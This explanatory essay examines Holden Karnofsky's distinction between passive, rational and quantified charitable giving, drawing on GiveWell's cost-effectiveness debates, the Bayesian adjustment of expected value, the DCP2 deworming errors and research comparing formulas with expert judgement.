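# Karnofsky on passive, rational and quantified giving

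## The three ways of choosing where to give

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Passive vs. rational vs. quantified* on its blog on 8 August 2013. He argued that people confuse making charitable giving more analytical with converting the effect of every gift into a single figure, such as dollars per life saved, so that a donor can rank all charities. He was enthusiastic about the analysis but had mixed feelings about the single figure. In his view, a donor can compare options carefully without a formula that settles the answer. To distinguish this approach from the others, he divided giving into passive, rational and quantified styles.

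GiveWell began in 2007, when a few people working in finance wanted to know where their donations would do the most good. By 2013 it was publishing a short list of "top charities" with its full reasoning. GiveWell (2012) named three: the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets; GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households in Kenya; and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats children for parasitic worms. In 2013 GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities and $0.90 million to projects from a newer arm, GiveWell Labs.

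Labs had a wider scope, covering giving opportunities of any form in any sector. Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, gave it about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had committed beforehand. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, explained that a public recommendation might bring a charity $1,000 or $1 million, so GiveWell could not recommend a project that needed a fixed sum. He also wanted to be useful to people giving millions. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces Labs to a 2011 meeting with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were then launching their foundation, Good Ventures. Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky served as its chief executive and left in April 2024. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined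 the AI company Anthropic in January 2025.

### Cost-effectiveness, DALYs and expected value

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a calculation of how much good a dollar does. In GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness of nets vs. deworming vs. cash transfers* (2012), Karnofsky estimated that bednets cost about $1.36 per person protected for a year, and about $2,300 per child's life saved. The $1.36 figure is calculated from the cost of distributing a net, how many people it covers and how long it lasts. The $2,300 figure also requires an estimate of how many child deaths nets prevent, and it ranged from roughly $1,700 to $5,500 depending on the assumptions.

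Deworming rarely saves a life, so comparing it with nets takes a common unit. The usual one in global health is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures health lost:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived in ill health × severity weight)

The weights in a DALY come largely from surveys of people's attitudes. GiveWell's *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* gives blindness a weight of 0.6, so a disease that permanently blinds five thirty-year-olds counts as about as bad as one that kills three. A good health programme averts many DALYs per dollar, but the total doesn't show which harms it averted. By GiveWell's arithmetic, one DALY can stand for a year of life lost, 1.67 years of blindness or 5.24 significant malaria episodes. Karnofsky was already complaining about this in 2008, in a comment under the GiveWell post. He wrote that focusing on DALYs was like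 publishing an object's volume when people want its length, width and height.

Expected value is a way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a project certain to save 80.

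GiveWell accepted maximising expected good as the goal. In *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012), it even told donors not to spread their money around merely to reduce risk. But in its post on nets and deworming, it denied that this goal obliges anyone to fund the charity with the highest *calculated* figure. It thought a calculation should get less weight the less robust it is.

### Heart against head

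Karnofsky wrote in the GiveWell post that people usually sort attitudes to giving into "emotional/intuitive" and "rational/quantitative". He disliked this division because reason is not the opposite of emotion, and because if everyone takes "rational" to mean "quantitative", the real faults of quantification discredit anyone who wants to think hard about a gift.

Karnofsky also suggested that careful reasoning tends to go with stronger feeling, because people try hardest to be rational about decisions with high stakes and emotional weight and put less thought into those they think don't matter. He offered no data for this, and exceptions are easy to find. Few people choose a spouse by systematic comparison, for example. But his argument requires only that careful reasoning and strong feeling can go together, as they do when a parent chooses a surgeon for a sick child.

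Five days later, in GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013), Karnofsky reported that the most common advice GiveWell and Good Ventures received about picking a cause was the opposing view, "choose what you're passionate about". People feared that a commitment reached through analysis would be neither genuine nor lasting. He replied that trying to do as much good as possible is itself a passion.

### Three ways to buy a printer

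Passive decision-making means choosing whatever is salient or easy to choose. In the GiveWell post, the passive buyer takes the first printer in the search results, the first affordable one in the shop, or the one a friend suggests. The passive giver supports the charity that telephones or the friend who is fundraising. A moving story can also bring on guilt that a donation relieves, which makes giving easier than refusing for the moment. Karnofsky believed most people choose charities this way, though he cited no figures.

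Karnofsky defines rational decision-making as an effort to make the best possible choice among all viable alternatives, according to the chooser's own values and given limited information and limited means of getting more. A rational buyer filters printers on Amazon by price, ranking and reviews, then compares the remaining ones in a document by printing speed, print quality and the desk space they take up. The buyer adds published reviews and friends' experiences to the document, narrows the options by the most important criteria, perhaps builds a limited index or two, and reaches a decision that "considers – but does not commit to a formula regarding" what the document contains. The buyer then explains the choice to someone else, in case it overlooks anything. Karnofsky admitted that this might be overkill for a printer.

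Quantified decision-making means committing to one universal metric and formally scoring every option on it. For the printer, the metric might be net present dollars gained, which is everything the printer will ever save its owner minus everything it will cost, in today's money. In an invented example that ignores the discount for future years, the printer spares its owner ten trips to a copy shop a year for four years. Each trip is worth $6 in time and trouble, so the gain is $240. Subtracting the $100 price, $40 for hours lost to paper jams and $50 for the desk space leaves a score of $50. The buyer scores every model this way and buys the one with the highest score. Every figure except the price is an estimate, and valuing each trip at $4 instead would lower this printer's score to minus $30.

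Nick Beckstead, commenting under the post, thought the printer example was biased against the quantified approach. Printers are familiar and their owners soon learn whether they work, whereas a donor may never find out whether a charity did. Karnofsky answered that he had purposely picked a case where the quantified approach looks self-evidently inferior, to show people who conflate the two styles that they can differ. The important part of the analogy, for him, was having a lot of disparate information that nobody can convert to one scale without guesswork. He meant the example to illustrate a distinction rather than refute anyone, and made his tighter arguments against a single formula in other posts.

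### The same procedure for charities

Giving purely by expected disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per dollar is like choosing a printer by scoring each option in dollars. GiveWell's procedure was closer to comparing printers in a document with columns. Karnofsky listed its steps in the GiveWell post: consider a wide range of options, narrow them in stages using the best rules of thumb available, find the questions that matter to the decision and can be investigated, investigate them and write up the results, then put everything in one place and argue about it before deciding.

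The GiveWell guide of December 2012 outlines how staff narrowed the field. They drew hundreds of charities from tax records and the grant lists of major foundations, then looked for groups that published evidence of their impact or ran programmes with strong independent evidence. They concluded that international aid offered the most direct benefit per dollar, and within aid they settled on a few interventions, including bed nets, deworming and cash transfers. They then searched for charities that would use extra money to deliver more of these. This excluded some excellent programmes, such as vaccination, because other funders had already taken the best opportunities. For the remaining charities, staff interviewed management at length, made a field visit of several days and reviewed the academic literature.

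Karnofsky valued cost-effectiveness figures because they bring hidden assumptions into the open and start debates that would not otherwise happen. He also thought quantified decision-making was almost certainly the best method when people can estimate every relevant input with high precision, as they may be able to in simpler or more technical questions. He did not think people could do this when choosing a charity or a printer.

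GiveWell's comparison of nets and deworming is a good example of making assumptions explicit. Karnofsky, his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld and their colleague Alexander Berger each filled in the same spreadsheet with their own best guesses. The main benefit in question for deworming was developmental, since children free of worms may earn more as adults.

| Assumption or result | Hassenfeld | Karnofsky | Berger |
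|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one person's developmental benefit, relative to a life saved | 20% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Chance that the key deworming study would replicate | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Effect of a year of SCI's treatment, relative to that study | 33% | 24% | 100% |
| Deworming: cost per equivalent life saved | $1,668 | $3,813 | $2,981 |
| Nets: cost per equivalent life saved | $1,564 | $2,004 | $2,027 |

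Berger trusted the deworming research most but put the least value on what it measured, and his figure was between the other two. Three people arguing in general terms about whether deworming "works" could easily have missed that they also disagreed about ethics. Karnofsky was much less sure of the final figures in the bottom rows. He doubted that they added substantial information beyond their makers' intuitions.

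Karnofsky used another analogy for the proper use of such numbers before he thought of the printer. Knowing the prices of an apple and an orange helps someone choose between them more than a "cost per unit of food-enjoyment" based on a guess about the enjoyment.

### Where the lines fall

The definitions are clear in typical cases but less so in borderline ones, which readers of the GiveWell post soon raised. A commenter named Tiago objected that quantified estimates need not be precise. He argued that options often differ by a factor of ten or more, which a rough calculation can show, and cited Michael Clemens's estimate that open borders would double world GDP. Karnofsky agreed that such calculations help but objected to making them "the only or primary tool for decisionmaking". The style of giving therefore depends on how a donor uses a calculation, however rigorous it is. A donor who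 decides solely on a crude guess at dollars per life saved is giving in the quantified style, while commissioning a meticulous model and then weighing it against other evidence belongs to the rational style.

Scorecards are harder to classify. Ben Todd asked why GiveWell did not score charities on "proven", "cost-effective" and "scalable" and combine the scores in a model. Read literally, Karnofsky's definition of quantified giving seems to cover this, since a combined score is a universal metric. But he replied that quantified giving is the subcategory of structured evaluation that bases every decision on an explicit estimate of good accomplished, and a weighted scorecard makes no such estimate. A scorecard that binds its user isn't rational giving in his sense either, because the user has committed to a formula. Such a scorecard fits none of the three styles, and Karnofsky did not resolve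 this.

GiveWell did not go as far as Todd proposed. Its announcement of the 2012 top charities rated each on four criteria in words, without weights or a total. For example, it rated the evidence behind nets "very strong" and the cost-effectiveness of deworming "highly uncertain, though may be strongest". Karnofsky told Todd that many of the ratings would not fit a scale of one to ten and, more importantly, that GiveWell had no independent way to set the weights. He said that if there were a long enough track record to test weightings against, he would use the best one even when it contradicted his intuitions. With so few cases, GiveWell could only check whether the scorecard agreed with its existing judgements, which he called circular. His objection is to scorecards without data, and it does not settle whether a good scorecard would choose better than a good judge.

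Some people rank their options numerically and then overrule the ranking. Checking the numbers does not by itself mean that a person has stopped using the quantified style, since Karnofsky's quantified printer buyer also makes "adjustments that come up on sanity checks". According to the GiveWell guide, GiveWell examined a widely cited estimate in 2011 that deworming cost $3.41 per DALY averted, found several errors in the spreadsheet behind it, and arrived at $326.43. A donor who enters the corrected number and funds whichever option then ranks first is still following the metric.

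In 2012, GiveWell ranked GiveDirectly second and SCI third among its top charities, even though it estimated that SCI's deworming was two to five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveWell's *More on the ranking of our top charities* (2012) says that GiveWell had more confidence in GiveDirectly as an organisation and a clearer idea of what it would do with more money. GiveWell also expected to learn more from supporting GiveDirectly and saw promise in its experiment with a rare form of aid. Staff disagreed about how much each reason counted but agreed unanimously on the ranking. They had found no mistake in the estimate but gave these other reasons more weight, which is rational giving in Karnofsky's sense.

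A drawback of this approach was that readers could not reproduce the staff's overall judgement, whereas anyone could open the cost-effectiveness spreadsheet and change its inputs. One commenter, Eric Friedman, wrote that he had been struggling to understand the GiveDirectly recommendation and that the explanation only partly cleared it up.

### Passive giving and passive funding

Four months before the August post, Karnofsky (2013) used "passive" in a different sense in *Challenges of Passive Funding*. A passive funder chooses among other people's proposals. An active funder helps develop or leads the strategy, and finds partners to carry it out. One of his examples was the Gates Foundation, which had been integral to creating several of the organisations it funds, including the vaccine alliance GAVI. Karnofsky's instinct was to be as passive as feasible, since a good charity generally knows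 its field better than its funders do.

Passive giving concerns how hard the donor looks before choosing, while passive funding concerns who designs the work, so a donor can be passive in one sense but not the other. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, described GiveWell's whole approach from 2007 to 2011 as passive because it looked for the best existing organisations and supported them with no strings attached, though choosing them took laborious comparison. Conversely, a foundation that designs an elaborate programme around the first cause that interests its founder is an active funder that chose its cause passively.

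Passive funding also limited how much a funder could compare. Karnofsky writes that when GiveWell Labs considered simply asking major charities for their best unfunded projects, it found no detailed write-ups ready for review. Charities wrote those for particular funders, and often with them, so a funder had to say what interested it before it had much to choose from.

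## The case against letting one formula decide

In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky gave four reasons for not committing to a single formula. Converting every fact into one unit takes so much guesswork that it can obscure the facts a donor knows well. One wrong or missing number can ruin an otherwise sound analysis. A donor learns less from an hour of work on the formula than from an hour of ordinary investigation. Finally, weighing evidence informally amounts to combining several models, so a few bad inputs do less damage. He gave each reason only a few sentences in 2013, but he had defended most of them at length in 2011 and did so again in 2014.

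### Reliable facts and rough conversions

Karnofsky's preference for bednets over deworming illustrates what a conversion can leave out. He explained it in the comments on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Deaths are easier to count than illness. Several randomised trials and national campaigns had found similar effects from nets, while he knew of only one randomised study that tried to capture deworming's wider effects, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. He also had a clear idea of what malaria does to people, but doubted that he could predict the symptoms of someone with worms. These differences all affect how wrong an estimate of cost per DALY might be, and he couldn't imagine a reasonable way to include them in the calculation.

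In the post itself, he gave a mathematical reason to care about such differences. He began by comparing a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, applies this caution in its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

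Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out a more general version. The donor starts with a prior, which is what they believe about a charity's value before seeing the estimate. Set the average charity at 0 and measure value in standard deviations of the prior, so that a charity at 1 is better than about 84% of the others. An estimate then puts a charity at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. If the prior and the error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, Bayes's rule gives an average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

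adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

A donor who goes by the raw figures prefers an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 to an estimate of 4 with an error of 1. After the adjustment, the 4 is worth twice as much as the 10. If both estimates have the same error, though, the donor divides both by the same number and the ranking doesn't change. The argument therefore applies when one estimate is rougher than the other, as when a donor compares a well-studied net programme with a guess about medical research.

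Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong, objected to the charts when Karnofsky posted a copy of GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* there. The charts showed an estimate of 10 against a prior of 0, and Yudkowsky thought the two could not both be right. With an error of 1, an estimate that high should turn up less than once in a trillion tries, so anyone who gets one should suspect a mistake rather than settle on 5. This objection is fair for precise estimates, but it matters less for the rough ones that worried Karnofsky, because an estimate of 10 is unremarkable when the error is also 10.

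### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky also used the formula to answer a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the victim multiplies the harm by even a tiny probability, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Discounting the threatened harm by 99.99% doesn't help, because the remaining 0.01% still grows with the number the stranger names.

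Karnofsky assumed that the error in such a wild claim is as large as the claim itself, so s equals X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and falls as X grows further, so the stranger weakens the threat by exaggerating it. A claim of a million is worth 100 after the 99.99% discount but only about a millionth after Karnofsky's adjustment.

The result depends heavily on how fast the error grows. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, raised this in a comment on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011. He doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2 the adjusted value still falls eventually, but with the square root it becomes X ÷ (1 + X), which never falls. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope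 figures, the chance that the true value is no better than average stays about the same however high the figure is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. That seems right for a mugger, who can add zeros at will. It is less convincing when an estimate is high because someone has counted very many people at risk.

Other critics objected to the bell-curve prior. Carl Shulman, commenting on the same post, pointed out that under a normal distribution, the odds of a charity being seven standard deviations above the middle are one in hundreds of billions. A donor with that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution did far more good than typical charity. Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. Tracking dangerous asteroids cost a few million dollars a year, which was an immensely good use of money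 if humanity has a long future. Since the prior all but rules out such good uses of money, the donor would have to conclude that humanity almost certainly does not have a long future.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should apply a normal prior directly to lives saved, but he thought a log-normal prior (a bell curve on the logarithm of lives saved) was defensible. Ord thought a log-normal curve still gives too little probability to extreme successes, and none to charities that do harm. Karnofsky answered that his conclusion should hold under any prior in which the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, though he said he had not proved this.

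The disagreement is partly about facts. A commenter in the forum discussion *How much do you believe your results* argued that the adjustment has a large effect only when the true differences between projects are about as large as the errors in measuring them. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, ordinary errors won't hide them. But the errors in charity estimates are sometimes much larger, and the published figure for deworming was wrong by a factor of about 100.

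### Correcting the calculation or replacing it

Ord agreed with much of the 2011 post. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, he wrote, the best guess for their next score is lower, and Giving What We Can already made informal adjustments of this kind. But he thought Karnofsky had failed to separate the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value from the question of how to calculate that value. The adjustment only affects the calculation. Ord was right about the mathematics, because X ÷ (1 + s²) is itself an expected value. A donor who knew the prior and the error could rank every charity by it and would still be letting one formula decide.

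Karnofsky therefore needed a further claim, that people usually can't write the prior down well. David Barry, another commenter, showed by calculation how much depends on the prior. He took a published figure of roughly $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a worm disease, assumed that it described a charity at the edge of the best 5%, and worked out what a typical charity would cost per life saved. On a log-normal curve, the best 5% begins 1.65 standard deviations above the middle. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the typical charity costs about $4,500. If they differ by only a factor of ten, it costs about $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate itself, so his figures are only starting points for the adjustment. They still differ seventeenfold,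 depending on an assumption that nobody could check.

Karnofsky said he could not usefully name a prior for charities. It might be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and he had no figures for any of them. He believed his intuition drew on far more experience than he could list, so a written prior would be less accurate. Amodei wrote that expected value may be the right goal and still be a poor working method, just as nobody would try to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on earth. He had written the mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, and thought that using it to compute better ones would be much harder.

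Barry replied that people can model their intuitions approximately, and that some people's intuitions are wrong. Karnofsky had already admitted in the post that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

GiveWell's later practice supports both sides. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, describes how staff cut the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, because nobody had replicated the result and it seemed too large given the modest effects on schooling. The cut is an informal use of a prior, applied to a single input. Staff explained that they can better judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure for a whole programme is. They also conceded that they can't tell whether the cut makes their estimate more accurate,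 because nobody observes the true effect.

Others have used the exact formula on such inputs. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) applied it to water chlorination in Kenya, where direct evidence suggested an 8% fall in mortality and indirect evidence suggested 3.5%. A plain average gives 5.75%, but weighting by inverse variance gives a lower figure because the direct evidence was less certain. Karnofsky's pessimism about written priors therefore seems better justified for whole charities than for the individual numbers in a model.

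### One wrong input

The deworming figure of $3.41 per DALY came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 report that the Gates Foundation funded with $3.5 million. The figure made deworming the second most cost-effective health programme in the report, after hygiene promotion. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) explains that staff came to doubt the figure because it didn't fit what they knew about deworming and another study had put the cost at $280. They corresponded with six scholars over several months before they obtained the spreadsheet behind it.

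Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom of one infection, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. For Latin America, the calculation assumed that about 22% of children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, when the correct figure was about 0.23%. The spreadsheet's author had counted every child at risk as impaired, although only about 5% of them were, and had used the number of cases per million children as the number among 208,530 children. The severity weight was also wrong, because a table in an earlier publication had swapped the weights for cognitive impairment and intestinal blockage. This gave the impairment a weight of 0.463, almost as high as blindness, instead of 0.024. Together, these errors implied that roundworm caused a loss of 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children of that age, compared with an official total of 31,000.

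GiveWell found five errors in all. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* (2011) lists the figures its staff reached along the way, including these:

| Version of the estimate | Cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Roundworm severity weight corrected | $23.92 |
| All five errors corrected | $326.43 |
| Long-term effects added | $138.28 |
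| Separate estimate by Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer | $82.54 |

The calculation multiplies the number of sick children by the severity of their illness, so a hundredfold error in one factor makes the result wrong by nearly as much. The chapter had 18 authors, many of them leading experts on these worms, and other researchers cited the figure widely for five years without noticing the error. Karnofsky's explanation was that nobody can check a cost per DALY against everyday knowledge of a disease, and that the experts best placed to spot a mistake rarely have the time or spreadsheet skills to look for one.

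The case is strong evidence that a formula can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence for informal judgement, because GiveWell had cited the figure too, and a careful donor who weighed it alongside other things would also have started from an estimate a hundred times too favourable. GiveWell's staff found the mistake by comparing the figure with independent evidence and then checking the spreadsheet, which was possible only because someone had written the reasoning down. The correction also didn't make deworming a poor use of money. Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases* accepted the error but judged the corrected figure too pessimistic. GiveWell agreed, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80.

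Shulman thought the remedy was to spend more on checking. The $3.5 million was tiny compared with the billions that governments spend on aid, and a similar sum could pay independent teams to look for flaws in the estimates. Karnofsky accepted that this would remove most errors of the kind GiveWell had found, but he thought a dilemma would remain. A simple estimate is too crude and too sensitive to its inputs to apply to a particular charity, while a detailed one is so complicated that few outsiders can check it.

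A missing input can do similar damage, as GiveWell later found with its own deworming model. The model assumed that the boost to adult income lasted 40 years without shrinking. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* reported that this conflicted with data from the main study GiveWell relied on. GiveWell added an adjustment for decay and credited the critics, as Cohen explained in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. The institute's researchers found the gap by replicating the model, and they could not have replicated an overall impression.

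### What an hour of work buys

After the deworming case, GiveWell tentatively leaned against putting more resources into cost-effectiveness estimates, because it thought even a well-funded team of experts had not made them reliable. In the comments on the 2013 post, Karnofsky predicted that a quantified investigation would improve a donor's decisions less than a rational one with the same budget, whether large or small. More research can't make some of the most important inputs precise, so he expected the formula to stay rough no matter how much was spent on it.

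His November 2011 follow-up gives this some mathematical support. Suppose a donor has K independent estimates of a charity's value, each equal to X with an error of X. Combining them reduces the error to X ÷ √K, so the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X²/K). If X is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, 2 with 25 and 5 with 100. When there is little evidence, a donor gains more by adding independent checks than by finding a charity with a higher X.

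Karnofsky doubted that additional cost-effectiveness models would be independent, because they tend to reuse the same data and simplifications. The chlorination analysis has this problem, since its two estimates share some sources of evidence and the calculation doesn't account for the overlap. He preferred to examine a charity from unrelated angles and look for ways its story might be false, which he compared to investigative journalism.

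That is a good reason to collect varied evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence has to stay outside a formula. In a comment on the 2013 post, Nick Beckstead asked why someone couldn't investigate in all these ways and then produce a figure. Karnofsky agreed that the quantified approach can include consulting other people. In 2011, Beckstead had also questioned whether the DCP2 calculations had used many resources. He guessed that far more work had gone into its long chapters than into the spreadsheets. Neither he nor Karnofsky had data on what an hour of each kind of work yields, so the claim about efficiency remains a prediction.

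### Vaccines and space colonisation

Karnofsky's fullest defence of informal weighing is *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published by GiveWell in June 2014. Sequence thinking means chaining best guesses together in a single model and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means considering the conclusions of several different models and limiting the weight of any that is very uncertain. He illustrated them with a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely.

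A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each charity and then discounts for doubt. In Karnofsky's example, the vaccine figure is halved because the evidence may be overstated, and halved again for doubts about the organisation. The space figure is cut in turn by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts favour vaccines, and another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine figure and one part in 8,000 of the space figure. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which it could easily be with billions of future lives in the calculation.

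A cluster thinker given the same facts chooses the vaccine charity, which has a good and fairly solid estimate, the better organisation, expert support and a better record for charities of its type. The space charity's higher estimate counts in its favour, but it is too uncertain for its size to decide the matter. Similarly, Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

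Karnofsky had several reasons to expect better decisions from not letting one formula decide. The economist Robin Hanson justified his plan to have his body frozen after death with a chain of ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80% likely. If the true probability of one is 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the conclusion no longer follows. Karnofsky thought such mistakes usually make unusual actions look better than they are, so correcting them tends to move people back towards conventional choices. He also imagined a drunk person who reasons that they should jump from a height. Giving the argument less weight because they are drunk won't help much, since they have to guess how much less, so it is safer to set a firm limit on what any strange argument can justify.

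Robert Wiblin described a drawback of this limit in a comment. Suppose the space charity loses narrowly, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. Space colonisation now matters enormously more, but the charity already had the highest possible score for importance, so it loses by the same margin as before. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often, but in the cases where the most is at stake, so it may do worse on average. Karnofsky disagreed and thought that an ideal reasoner could respond to the discovery in this way. Beckstead worried that a well-run, transparent opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity by scoring well on everything except the value of its work. Karnofsky replied that uncertainty limits an argument's weight, so a well-supported claim that vaccines matter far more than opera can still decide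 the question.

Karnofsky conceded that sequence thinking has many strengths. It exposes assumptions to criticism, helps people notice when one problem is far larger than another, and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would block. He also thought it was often necessary for understanding a subject deeply. He had at first dismissed several arguments as naive chains of logic, including the case for helping people in poor countries over people in rich ones, but later found that their proponents had done more work than he had assumed. He even thought the world had a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. He explored questions with sequence thinking but used cluster thinking to make the final choice.

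Outsiders have a hard time checking that final choice. Karnofsky wrote that a good cluster thinker, asked for a reason, may offer one unconvincing argument because the rest are hard to put into words. Helen Toner commented that this looks much like rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other, in both directions. Beckstead worried about the same fault in himself, since someone with ten arguments can lose one and carry on with nine. In its 2023 paper on uncertainty, GiveWell still endorsed cluster thinking, although it called cost-effectiveness estimates its most important perspective. It also said it had no fully formed view of how to apply the qualitative arguments consistently across programmes.

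## Whether judgement or a formula should have the last word

GiveWell's staff collected the evidence, including any cost-effectiveness figures, and then used their judgement to decide. Carl Shulman objected to this order in a comment on the GiveWell post. He wrote that various studies suggest people are more accurate when they put their intuitive judgements into a formula than when they use numbers to inform their intuition. His example was a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team was competing in it, had reported that weighted averages of many people's forecasts beat the individual forecasters by substantial margins.

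Tetlock was also testing what happens when people see the algorithms at work. He had put the best 2% of his forecasters, whom he called "super forecasters", into five teams of 12 and varied their access to the algorithms. He suspected access might help, but some colleagues he respected thought it would hurt. When Shulman asked for a prediction, Karnofsky guessed, with low confidence, that access would make most people less accurate and super forecasters more accurate.

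Karnofsky thought the tournament had little bearing on his post, because combining many people's forecasts is different from combining one person's beliefs about many aspects of a charity. They do differ, because averaging cancels out different people's errors, and a lone donor has nobody to average with. But GiveWell had several staff, so it could have collected their independent rankings of the charities and averaged them. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, note that combining even a small number of judgements can make predictions much more accurate.

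Karnofsky accepted that a formula can often beat intuition when there are enough past cases with known results to build it from. He doubted that uncalibrated formulas would do so, and asked Shulman for evidence. He raised the same objection to Ben Todd's scorecard. There were so few past cases that GiveWell could test the weights only against its own judgements, which would be circular. Nick Beckstead was somewhat suspicious of scoring charities this way, but as he understood the research, people had the same suspicion and then did worse than the formulas.

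Todd also wanted Karnofsky to argue against the better version of quantification in the book *How to Measure Anything*. Karnofsky declined because he was writing about one specific method that people often confuse with rational giving.

### Formulas without a track record

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas since the 1950s, usually by having both predict something that researchers can check, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies from research on health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

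Karnofsky could accept all of this where researchers had set a formula's weights using cases with known outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is harder for him to accommodate, because it describes formulas that beat experts even though nobody had set their weights this way. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology. Its ratings correlated at .19 with faculty members' later ratings of the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dawes took three facts about each student (test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total correlated at .48 with the later ratings.

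The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, but other studies that Dawes collected had similar results. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcome. Researchers tested the fitted weights on cases they had not used to set them.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | .28 | .31 | .34 | .46 |
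| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .48 | .38 |

Fitted weights did clearly better than equal ones only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where researchers had 861 patients. With 90 students and ten variables for each, equal weights did slightly better. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable to beat equal ones. GiveWell rated its charities on four criteria, so by that rule it would have needed 60 to 80 charities with known results. Karnofsky was right that GiveWell couldn't fit weights, but on Dawes's evidence it could have used equal ones.

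Dawes also has a partial answer to the worry about circularity. Researchers modelled the judges by finding the weights that best reproduced their predictions, without using the actual outcomes. These models predicted the outcomes better than the judges did. For the psychiatric patients, the models beat 26 of the 29 psychologists they were based on. Dawes doubted that the models had captured any expertise, because random weights did about as well so long as each variable counted in the right direction. The advantage came from combining the facts in the same way every time. If GiveWell had fitted weights to its staff's past ratings, it would not have learned whether their priorities were right, but it might have made their decisions more consistent.

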